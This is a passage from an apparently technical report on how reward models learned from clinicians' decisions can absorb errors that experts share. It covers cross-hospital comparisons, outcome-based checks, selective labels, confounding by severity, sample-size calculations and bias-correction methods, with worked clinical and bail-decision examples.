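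In the first year after a move, a cardiologist's rate of using the procedure changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for each point of difference between the two regions' rates. A cardiologist who moved from a region at 40% to one at 55% would use the procedure about 9 to 12 points more often. The working paper found no further adjustment in later years, which is hard to explain if doctors learn local habits gradually.

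Other explanations seem unlikely. The result barely changed when Molitor included only hospitals with a catheterisation laboratory, so missing equipment was not the main cause. The effect was also just as large among patients who saw only one cardiologist on the first day, which suggests that the movers' own decisions changed and that the result did not come from new colleagues deciding for them.

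Cardiologists who moved late in their careers adapted about as much as those who moved early. If the same is true of other decisions, expertise weighting won't remove a local habit, because experienced newcomers adopt it too. But movers kept part of their old style. A cardiologist who had come from a region with a rate 10 points higher still had a rate about 1.7 points higher than a colleague at the same hospital.

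For the clinician who links hospitals A and C, this adaptation causes a serious underestimate. Suppose that she starts at A with its bias of −0.5, moves to C, where the bias is −1.5, and adopts two thirds of the difference. Her bias is now about −1.17, only 0.33 away from that of her new colleagues. A developer who assumes that she has not changed will conclude that the hospitals differ by 0.33, when they really differ by 1.0. (Molitor measured treatment rates and not rewards, so the two thirds is only a rough guide here.)

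Staff who move between hospitals are more useful evidence when the hospitals treat similar patients. If a newcomer's decisions shift towards those typical of hospital C, something about C is causing the shift, not just the kind of people it hires.

### Testing a model across hospitals

A common way to test whether a model works in new places is to leave one site out. The developer trains the reward model on every hospital but one, predicts the decisions at the remaining hospital, and repeats this for each hospital in turn. With equal numbers of decisions from A, B and C, the results are:

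| Hospital left out | Predicted use of the treatment | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 62% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 56% | 38% |

The model predicts B perfectly, although B's clinicians undervalue the treatment by 1.0. It does equally badly at A and C, although A is the closest to the truth. If all three hospitals undervalued the treatment by 1.5, the model would pass at every hospital while recommending the wrong action. So a good result means the model has learned something the hospitals have in common, which may be sound medicine or a shared error.

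A bad result may come from differences in patients or records rather than in clinicians' judgment. C's patients may be frailer in ways the records omit, or C may code heart failure differently, so that the model misclassifies some patients. The developer can check whether predictions also fail for decisions on which the hospitals have no reason to differ. If they do, the records are a more likely cause than a habit about one drug.

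Instead of leaving hospitals out, the developer can give each one its own term in the model:

log-odds of choosing the treatment = reward difference + site effect

The decisions determine only the sum of the reward difference and each site's effect, so the developer has to choose a zero point for the site effects, and that choice can decide the recommendation. If the site effects must average zero, as many statistical programs assume, the estimates for sites A, B and C are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the reward difference is 0. If A is the reference, the reward difference is 0.5 and the system recommends the treatment. If C is the reference, the reward difference is −0.5 and the system recommends the alternative. All three versions fit the decisions equally well. The developer should choose a reference site because she has outside evidence that its clinicians are right, not because it is the largest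 hospital or the first on the list.

A site effect also absorbs anything else that stays the same at a hospital, such as the payment contract or the lack of a pharmacist to advise on doses. A single term for each hospital can hide errors that cancel out. If a hospital tests too many patients with chest pain and too few with abdominal pain, its overall rate may look normal. It is therefore better to estimate a separate effect for each kind of decision.

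The most direct comparison is between override rates. The developer matches patients with similar records and clinicians with similar capability, then checks whether clinicians at one hospital override a recommendation more often than clinicians at another. If the decisions are independent, she needs about 250 matched decisions from each hospital to detect the difference between 62% at A and 50% at B with 80% power.

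Decisions are rarely independent, because each clinician makes many of them. If individual biases have a standard deviation of 1, two hospitals with 50 clinicians each will typically differ by about 0.2 just because they employ different people. With five clinicians each, the typical difference is 0.63, which is larger than the real difference between A and B. Individual variation can be considerable. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* cites a finding that caesarean rates vary twice as much within regions as between them.

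Override rates are comparable only if every hospital's clinicians receive the same recommendation. Suppose A and C each train their own system on local decisions. A's system recommends the treatment, C's recommends the alternative, and clinicians at both hospitals override the recommendation 38% of the time. The override rates are identical, but A's clinicians choose the treatment 62% of the time and C's choose it 38% of the time.

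Differences in how hospitals record decisions can also mislead. If one hospital's software logs a changed dose as a modification and another's logs it as a rejection followed by a new order, the second hospital will seem to reject more advice. A hospital will also seem to reject more advice if it records an override when a clinician postpones the advice until the next visit and other hospitals do not.

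Matching on records can't remove differences that the records don't contain, but random assignment sometimes can. *Uncovering waste in US healthcare* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2020) used the effectively random assignment of patients to ambulance companies to compare similar patients at different hospitals. This approach suits emergencies, but it offers little help with the choice between a new heart-failure drug and a referral, because those patients usually see a clinician they already know.

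### Which hospital is right?

Suppose these checks rule out patient mix and recording as explanations, and C still uses the treatment less than A. C may be too cautious, or it may be less skilled at the treatment. If it is less skilled, its patients benefit less, C is right to use the treatment less often, and making every hospital follow the same rule would harm some patients.

*Identifying Sources of Inefficiency in Healthcare* (Chandra and Staiger, 2020) separates these explanations using an economic model estimated on data from heart attack patients. Both mattered, as hospitals differed substantially in how well they performed the treatment and in how well they judged when to use it. Most hospitals used it too much, partly because they misjudged their own comparative advantage. A stylised calculation suggests that correcting the misallocation would raise the treatment's total benefit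 by 44%.

Treating the typical hospital as the standard can mislead when most hospitals overuse a treatment. A hospital that uses it less looks like the outlier but may be closer to the right rate. A reward model trained on all of the hospitals would learn the overuse, and a developer might then mistake the lower-use hospital's decisions for errors and try to correct them.

Adding hospitals helps most when they don't share the likely causes of an error. Ten hospitals in one city may employ graduates of the same medical school, and hospitals across a country may follow the same mistaken guideline. A hospital abroad, with different training and a different payment system, is less likely to share the error. If it doesn't, its decisions would differ from the others', although somebody would still have to find out which side was right.

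A shared AI adviser makes the hospitals more alike. Suppose A, B and C all adopt a system that recommends the alternative, and its advice changes half the decisions that would have favoured the treatment. Use of the treatment falls from 62%, 50% and 38% to 31%, 25% and 19%. The gap between A and C halves, from 24 points to 12, while care gets worse at all three. Developers should therefore keep records of decisions made before the system's launch and compare the sites using those.

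### Separating payment from capability

Payment is especially hard to rule out as the cause of a difference because it tends to vary with capability. Singh and colleagues expect clinicians to be more capable of starting heart-failure drugs where the organisation is paid for reaching health targets than where it earns money from referrals.

Imagine that a developer has data from one organisation of each kind:

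| | Paid for health targets | Paid for each service |
|---|---|---|
| More capable clinicians | 80% accept the drug | No data |
| Less capable clinicians | No data | 40% accept the drug |

Either payment or capability could explain all of the 40-point difference. Data from a single organisation would not separate the two explanations, since its contract hardly varies. Singh and colleagues propose comparing the same recommendation for the same kind of patient across organisations with different contracts and overlapping capability, which means filling in at least one of the empty cells. If capable clinicians who are paid for each service accept the drug 65% of the time, 15 points of the difference remain at equal capability and the other 25 are associated with capability.

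This comparison needs a measure of capability that does not come from the decisions. If capability is rated by agreement with a reward model that favours the drug, the developer could match a skilled internist who refers patients out of habit with a novice at the other organisation. The developer could then mistake the effect of payment for a lack of skill. A test on cases with known answers would avoid this if it measured whether the internist could manage the drug, not whether she usually chose to.

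The 25 points may also depend on payment. If the contract led one organisation to train its clinicians and the other not to, their difference in skill is partly an effect of payment. Comparing equally capable clinicians leaves out that effect. The 15 points measure how differently the same clinician would act in the other organisation today, but not how much care would change over ten years under another contract.

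Better evidence would come from clinics that change contracts while keeping their staff. Singh and colleagues mention that shifting contracts make the learned reward out of date, but these shifts also allow a useful comparison. If acceptance rises from 40% to 55% at clinics with a new contract and from 40% to 45% at similar clinics without one, the contract probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the increase. The early change may be smaller than the eventual one, since a clinic needs time to write dosing protocols and hire a pharmacist.

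When a clinician moves to an organisation with a different contract, her skills don't change, but the protocols and the pharmacist are already there on her first day. A sudden change in her decisions therefore can't come from a change in capability, and it may come from the new workplace rather than from payment. Molitor's data covered only patients in Medicare's traditional fee-for-service programme, and cardiologists still changed their practice substantially when they moved. The developer therefore also needs data on clinicians who move between organisations with the same contract, to measure how much new colleagues and a new workplace change decisions on their own.

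## What can patient outcomes and other outcome measures detect?

Even if every clinician, every hospital and the guideline undervalue the same drug, patients who go without it will still do worse than they would have with it. Outcomes such as hospital admissions can therefore reveal an error that all the experts share. But outcome data arrive late, are often incomplete and are hard to attribute to one decision.

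### How the outcome anchor works

For the outcome anchor, Singh and colleagues test the finished reward model on separate cases with known patient outcomes. They reject the model if the actions it scores higher are associated with worse outcomes. They keep outcomes out of training so that the two kinds of evidence don't contaminate each other.

Suppose the learned reward ranks a referral above the SGLT2 inhibitor, but among similar patients in the test set, 10% of those referred were later hospitalized, compared with 7.4% of those who started the drug (a 26% relative reduction, as in the trials). The reward model fails this test because it ranks the action with the worse outcome higher.

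Singh and colleagues don't specify how strong the association has to be, or whether the test should cover all recommendations at once. A single overall test can miss a serious error. In the imagined clinic, 50 of the 1,000 patients need a cardiologist. Suppose the model's preferred actions raise the rate of bad outcomes from 20% to 40% for those 50, but lower it from 12% to 10% for the other 950. The overall rate is then 11.5% under the model's preferred actions and 12.4% under the alternatives, so the model passes. As in a guideline audit, the developer has to test each recommendation separately.

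Singh and colleagues also expect outcomes to show whether the system has sorted overrides correctly, because overrides that come from a lack of skill should lead to worse results. But a skilled clinician's mistaken override should also lead to worse results, so a bad result can show that an override was wrong without showing why.

### Does starting again help?

When a model fails the test, Singh and colleagues restart the training "with stronger capability priors", which presumably means relying more on credentials and experience.

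Strengthening the priors can correct suppression bias, where the less capable clinicians are wrong, but it increases the error when the most capable clinicians share it. In the earlier example of 100 clinicians, the 20 most capable were wrong about a good treatment, and the learned reward gap was about 1 − 2ω, where ω is their share of the influence. If stronger priors raise ω from 0.80 to 0.94, the gap moves from −0.6 to about −0.9. The new model also fails, and the procedure then calls for even stronger priors.

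Before restarting, the developer should check whose overrides went badly. If patients also did worse after overrides by the most highly rated clinicians, giving those clinicians more weight won't help.

Repeated restarts also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. If each wrong reward has a 10% chance of passing on a fresh set of patients, the chance that at least one of seven passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

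### Outcomes that nobody sees

The test needs outcomes for both actions, but the expert's decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lenders face this problem, called selective labels, when they turn down applicants. Mullainathan and Obermeyer faced it too, because only patients whom doctors tested had test results.

Hospital admissions are less selective, but records still miss some of them. Singh and colleagues point out that patients get care outside the network or change insurers, and that symptoms and slow decline often go unrecorded. Missing records can reverse a comparison. Suppose the true admission rates are 10% after a referral and 7.4% with the drug. If the system records 60% of admissions among referred patients, who often go to other hospitals, and 90% among those given the drug, it will show rates of 6.0% and 6.7%, making the referral look better.

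*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses selective labels in a study of bail decisions in a large American city. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

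A judge who releases only the safest defendants should see little misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% the algorithm rated lowest risk. But the judge will have detained some of the algorithm's 80%, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released.

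The court's case assignments helped to fill this gap. Defendants who came in at the same time got a judge almost at random, so different judges saw similar people. If one judge released everybody below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those she released below that score would be a good estimate for all defendants below it, including those whom other judges detained.

Where no judge released every defendant, the researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct is 15.7% for judges who release 80% of defendants and 15.2% for those who release 90%, the line reaches 14.7% at 100%, which matches the researchers' estimate for all defendants. They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

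By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% had all defendants been released, only about 9% of those the judges detained would have committed misconduct. The 9% is very rough, because a standard error of one point in the 14.7% becomes about six points in the 9%. Still, it suggests that the judges detained many of the wrong people.

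Without the near-random assignment, the researchers could only have considered the best and worst cases for the detained defendants, and the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

The decisions themselves gave little sign of who was skilled, because judges in the better and worse groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to some weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that they also reacted to unrelated cases. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, while the more skilled judges showed no such drop.

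These results are discouraging for a restart based on credentials. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were skilled. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Past outcomes were more informative. After an adjustment for statistical noise, the correlation between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of the period was 0.64.

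Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of skilled judges more reliably than they could identify individual ones. Their conclusion also depends on misconduct being the right standard, though they got similar results when they measured it by missed court dates alone, new arrests alone, or the estimated social cost of each offence. Few medical decisions have such a narrow legal aim, so a similar study of clinicians would have to defend its choice of outcome more carefully.

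### When sicker patients get different treatment

Even with complete records, comparing outcomes can mislead because clinicians choose treatments based on the patient's condition. If they give a drug mainly to sicker patients, those patients may do worse than others even though the drug helps them. Severity confounds the comparison because it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

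Suppose 1,000 patients have heart failure, half of them severe and half mild:

| Patients | What they got | Number | Admitted to hospital | Chance of getting it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 400 | 80 (20%) | 80% | 1.25 |
| Severe | Referral | 100 | 25 (25%) | 20% | 5 |
| Mild | Drug | 100 | 4 (4%) | 20% | 5 |
| Mild | Referral | 400 | 24 (6%) | 80% | 1.25 |

The drug does better in both groups. But overall, 84 of the 500 patients on the drug went into hospital (16.8%), compared with 49 of the 500 who were referred (9.8%). A developer who used these totals would reject a correct reward model and approve one that scored referral above the drug.

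One remedy is to weight each patient by 1 divided by the chance of getting the treatment that he or she got. Only one in five severe patients got a referral, so each of them counts five times, and together they represent all 500 severe patients. The weighted admission rates are

drug: (80 × 1.25 + 4 × 5) / 1,000 = 12%

referral: (25 × 5 + 24 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 15.5%

These are the rates we would expect if all 1,000 patients had got the drug or all had got a referral. The correction makes the estimates less precise. By the effective sample size formula from the discussion of expertise weighting, the 500 patients on the drug now give only as much precision as 320 equally weighted patients would.

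Weighting can't correct for something missing from the record. If severity were not recorded, every patient would appear to have a 50% chance of getting the drug. All the weights would be equal, and the result would again be 16.8% against 9.8%. This is a particular problem with overrides, because a clinician often has a good reason to override when she knows something the system doesn't. The adjustment is therefore least reliable for the overrides that are most likely to be right.

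Weighting also fails when nearly all clinicians make the same choice. If only one in 100 patients with mild illness got the drug, that patient would count 100 times, and a single hospital admission could decide the comparison. If none got it, there would be no treated patients to weight. So when more clinicians share an error, fewer patients have outcomes that could reveal it.

Chronic illness adds a complication because treatment changes over time. A drug may alter a patient's potassium level, which affects what the clinician prescribes next. Singh and colleagues name several methods for such problems, including weighting, but do not develop them. They warn that teams without expertise in causal inference should expect to learn associations that may differ from the effects of treatment.

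### An outcome can be the wrong one

Some of the outcomes Singh and colleagues propose would be poor tests of a shared error. One is the time until a heart-failure patient receives the treatment guidelines recommend. If the guidelines are wrong, a clinic that follows them faster scores better. Another is the cost of care, which can be a misleading measure of how ill people are.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they would need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this disparity would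 have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so it would have passed a test against costs. The researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with measures of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The study became a standard warning in medical AI about choosing what to predict, and the same warning applies to choosing an outcome anchor.

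A physiological measurement can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987.

According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, CAST assigned 755 patients to one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, but patients taking them were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so the researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that a second part, with a third drug, ended in 1992 because of excess deaths.

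A reward model that favoured these drugs would therefore have looked right against an outcome anchor based on heart recordings, but wrong against one based on deaths. Singh and colleagues suggest both kinds of outcome for heart failure. Hospital admissions matter to patients directly, but a fall in a blood marker of heart strain is useful only if it goes with better health.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of how researchers report trials, describes a warning sign in an earlier trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. After six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on a placebo. Among the patients whose hearts the researchers could still record, 8% of those on the drug had severe rhythm problems, compared with 38% of those on the placebo. The researchers called the drug effective against irregular heartbeats and noted that they had not designed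 the study to measure survival. The heart recordings were also selective labels, because they excluded patients who had died.

Even when researchers measure the right outcome, the result applies only to the patients they studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the CAST result too far, to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not included. A developer who finds that a recommendation harms one group should be similarly careful about withdrawing it for everyone.

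### A measure that exposed what experts missed

Patients can sometimes report what experts overlook. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Alternatively, the grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations, may miss some of the damage.

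Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-rays, without using the radiologists' grades. The grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and White patients, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore seemed to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades don't measure.

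A model trained to imitate the radiologists would have learned to overlook those signs too. Adding more radiologists wouldn't have helped, because they all used the same grading system. Giving more weight to the most accurate ones wouldn't have helped either, if accuracy was measured by that system.

This result warrants some caution because a model that predicts pain might use signs of who the patient is as well as signs of damage. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that image models can recognise a patient's race from X-rays, even though human experts can't. Pain reports also depend on how people describe what they feel. These reports are good evidence that the grades are incomplete, but surgeons would need to know whether patients selected by the new score benefit from treatment.

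### How many patients does the test need?

The number of patients depends on how common the outcome is and how much the action changes it. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two outcome rates. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall in hospital admissions from 10% to 7.4%, this gives

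7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0685) / 0.026² ≈ 1,840

So the test needs about 3,680 patients in total. In the earlier example where every clinician shared an error, a reward model could learn the wrong ranking from about nine decisions.

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more patients. If the drug lowered admissions only from 10% to 8.7%, half as much, each group would need about 7,900. Shorter follow-up also raises the number needed. If only 3% of referred patients went into hospital within 90 days, detecting the same 26% reduction would take about 6,600 per group. These figures assume that patients' results are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, which could easily raise the numbers by half.

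With 500 patients per group, the test would detect the fall from 10% to 7.4% only about 31% of the time. A developer who treated the lack of a significant difference as a pass would approve the wrong reward in most cases. She should instead report the range of differences consistent with the data, and count a test as passed only if that range excludes serious harm.

### Better ratings, similar outcomes

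Two studies of the same AI adviser in Kenya show how far expert ratings and patient outcomes can diverge. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but can then ignore it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had involved it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

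About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinics had no patient report for about 60% of visits.

Another outcome in the study, whether patients sought care elsewhere afterwards, would have been misleading. Patients who received medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek it (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that these patients felt they had got what they needed. A system that treated not seeking care elsewhere as a sign of good care could learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

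The expert ratings also have weaknesses. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. When language models rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%, but Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate well. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

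Managers at Penda tracked how often clinicians left the tool's red alerts unresolved, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group. Anyone who trained a reward model on these decisions would be treating the drop as growing approval of the advice, although some of the drop may have been a response to the ranking.

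*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial that focused on patient outcomes, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Experts again preferred the work of clinicians with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

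After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and 103 clinicians were too few to even out such differences.

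Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was a reduction of five failures per 1,000 patients. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. For rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, they cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

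The experts may have been right that care improved. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so even a real improvement would prevent few treatment failures. It's also possible that the experts rewarded better notes, or held some of the same views about good care that the language model's output reflected. The trial can't distinguish these explanations. Its main outcome also depended partly on expert opinion, because a panel of physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures, and these could include a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

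### Which evidence should carry the most weight?

If several studies address the same recommendation, the developer should generally trust them in this order:

| Design | Why the groups are comparable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets which action or advice | Too few patients or clinicians; the wrong outcome; patients unlike the system's own |
| Quasi-random comparison | Something close to chance, such as the judge on duty, affects the decision | The assignment may not be random enough; the estimates may depend on extending a trend |
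| Adjusted observational comparison | Statistical adjustment balances the recorded differences | Unrecorded differences between patients; too few patients who got the other action |

Ranking studies by design assumes that they are similarly large and measure equally good outcomes. The lorcainide trial was randomised, but a reader who looked only at the heart recordings would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A large quasi-random study of deaths can be more useful than a small trial that measures a blood marker.

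Quasi-random comparisons work only when experts decide differently. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released because other judges released similar people. If every clinician refers every heart-failure patient, patients get the same decision whichever clinician they see, so comparing clinicians provides no evidence about the drug.

A trial can create the missing variation, but the number of patients it needs depends on what the researchers randomise. If they randomise only whether clinicians see the advice, and clinicians follow it for 20% of patients, a fall in admissions from 10% to 7.4% among those patients becomes a fall from 10% to 9.5% in the whole group. Detecting the smaller fall takes about 51,000 patients per group, compared with 1,840 for the larger one. Randomising the treatment itself takes far fewer patients, but it requires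 patients' consent and clinicians willing to prescribe a drug they believe is the worse choice.

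## How can training be changed to limit a shared error?

Outcome data are rarely complete enough to replace experts' decisions, so several methods keep the decisions and change how the model learns from them. Most of these methods also need information beyond the decisions, and they can remove only the errors that this information reveals.

### Following experts only where they agree

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that an outcome can be too narrow a target. It studies the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool predicts whether an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. Removal is a sign of serious danger, but many children at risk need a different kind of help, and a model trained only to predict removal learns to treat their cases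 as low-risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model on the experts' decisions in cases where nearly all experts would decide the same way, and on outcomes in all other cases. They cannot observe this agreement directly because only one worker handles each call.

They first fit a model that predicts the workers' decisions, then select the calls for which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. A worker's personal habit can look like a consensus in these calls, because one person on the night shift may handle nearly every call of a certain kind. The high probability would be good evidence of agreement if calls reached workers at random.

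To rule this out, they use influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more in training. The calculation works out how the extra weight would shift the model's parameters, and how that shift would change the prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues then rank the workers by influence and take the average rank, weighted by influence. If four workers have influences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the result is

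(1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2

This number would be 1 if one worker had all the influence. In the hotline study, a call qualified if the number exceeded 4 and more than 80% of the influence favoured the predicted decision. A call also qualified if no worker had more than a negligible influence.

The data covered 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its tool, so the tool's advice could not have caused the agreement. The researchers tested the models on two outcomes that were not used to train any of them: whether the social worker who visited the home substantiated the allegations, and whether the agency offered the family services.

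The model trained on removals was good at finding removals but gave low priority to many cases that ended in services or substantiated allegations. A model trained on the call workers' decisions did the reverse. The combined model found considerably more of the substantiated and service cases than the removals model did, and it was about as good at finding removals. The call workers evidently recognised risks that the outcome missed. (Social workers decide whether allegations are substantiated, though, so this test would not expose a mistaken belief that they share with the call workers.)

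De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that their decisions alone are not enough to tell whether they do. They simulated the problem with real emergency patients' vital signs and 20 imaginary triage experts. The score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who does not. A model trained on outcomes alone scored 0.795.

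| Simulated bias | Score of the combined model |
|---|---|
| Half of the experts deny priority to every woman | 0.816 |
| All experts deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and denies priority to all of them | 0.801 |
| All experts deny priority to every woman | 0.602 |

The 95% threshold explains most of this pattern. A bias that changes 80% of decisions is below the threshold, so the model learns about those patients from outcomes. In the earlier example, clinicians undervalue the SGLT2 inhibitor by 1.5 and 62% refer the patient, so the method would not learn from them to refer. It would learn to refer if the error were strong enough for 97% of clinicians to do so.

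De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend using expert agreement partly to fill gaps in the outcome data that arise when experts never take the action that would reveal an outcome. This is sensible if the experts agree because they know the answer, but a strong shared error causes the same gaps.

One check is to compare how often the model selects members of a demographic group with how often it selects everyone else, before and after it learns from the experts. In the simulation where the method failed, the difference shifted against women by 59 percentage points. It also shifted by 10 to 21 points in the three simulations where the method worked, so a large shift suggests a shared error but doesn't prove one. At the hotline, 50.0% of the calls in the top quarter of scores involved a Black child under the combined model, compared with 48.8% under the removals model. The check would miss an error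 that affects every group equally, such as undervaluing a drug for all patients.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

Another approach is to ask for more opinions on a case before using the decision for training. *JABER* describes a method for deciding when those opinions are worth having. The method tracks two unknowns together: whether the current label is right, and whether a shared bias is affecting its reviewers.

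Suppose that a clinician has labelled referral as better than the drug, and that two colleagues review the label and approve it. In JABER's model, the log-odds of approval are w if the label is right and −w if it is wrong, plus d if a shared bias favours the label. Take w = 1 and d = 2, and start with four equally likely explanations:

| Explanation | Chance that a reviewer approves | Probability before any review | Probability after two approvals |
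|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, no shared bias | 73% | 25% | 26% |
| Right label, shared bias | 95% | 25% | 44% |
| Wrong label, no shared bias | 27% | 25% | 4% |
| Wrong label, shared bias | 73% | 25% | 26% |

A method that ignores shared bias treats the two approvals as independent evidence, so each one multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The probability that the label is right rises from 50% to 73% after the first approval and to 88% after the second. A method that considers all four explanations raises it to only 70% after both approvals.

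The difference grows with more reviews. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, about 73% of reviewers will approve it. The method that assumes independence then becomes practically certain that the wrong label is right. The paper proves that this happens whenever d is greater than w. JABER's estimate settles at 50% in this example, because a 73% approval rate rules out only two of the explanations. The other two, a right label without bias and a wrong label with bias, would both produce exactly that rate.

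A fresh label can help distinguish a right label without bias from a wrong label with bias, provided the bias affects it less than it affects a review. Suppose a new clinician judges the case without seeing the first answer, and this reduces d to 0.5. She would agree with a right label 73% of the time if there is no bias, and with a wrong label 38% of the time if there is. If she disagrees, the odds move from even to 2.3 to 1 in favour of a wrong label. Hiding the first answer removes the pressure to approve it, but if she already holds the same false belief about the drug, d is still 2 and her answer is no more useful than another review.

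JABER plans several steps ahead when choosing whether to accept the label, request a review, a fresh label or a final judgment, or leave the case unresolved. It tries to minimise a loss that combines the costs of these steps with penalties for wrong and unresolved labels. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, its loss was 4.65% lower on average than that of a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced the loss by 10.05% compared with planning one step. In an experiment where language models checked factual claims, JABER made no labelling errors, and its costs were 2.67% lower than with separate tracking and 16.99% lower than with one-step planning.

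These gains are modest, and a lower loss does not always mean fewer mistakes. In one simulated setting with a high penalty for errors, JABER accepted wrong labels in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for the method that assumes independence. When the penalty was a quarter as large, JABER accepted more wrong labels than the other method (26.4% against 22.1%), because the penalty was too small to justify further checks. The simulations also gave JABER the correct values of w and d, which a hospital would have to estimate from cases with known answers.

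### Combining a few trusted answers with many decisions

Cases with known answers can also correct the training directly. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of trusted labels from people with a much larger set of biased labels from an AI system. For an adviser that learns from overrides, the clinicians' decisions would be the biased labels, and the trusted labels would have to come from trials or patient outcomes.

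The basic idea is easiest to see with percentages. Suppose that clinicians chose the drug in 40% of 10,000 cases. In another 100 randomly chosen cases, researchers have established that the drug was right for 60 patients, while the clinicians chose it for 42. A standard correction gives

60% + (40% − 42%) = 58%

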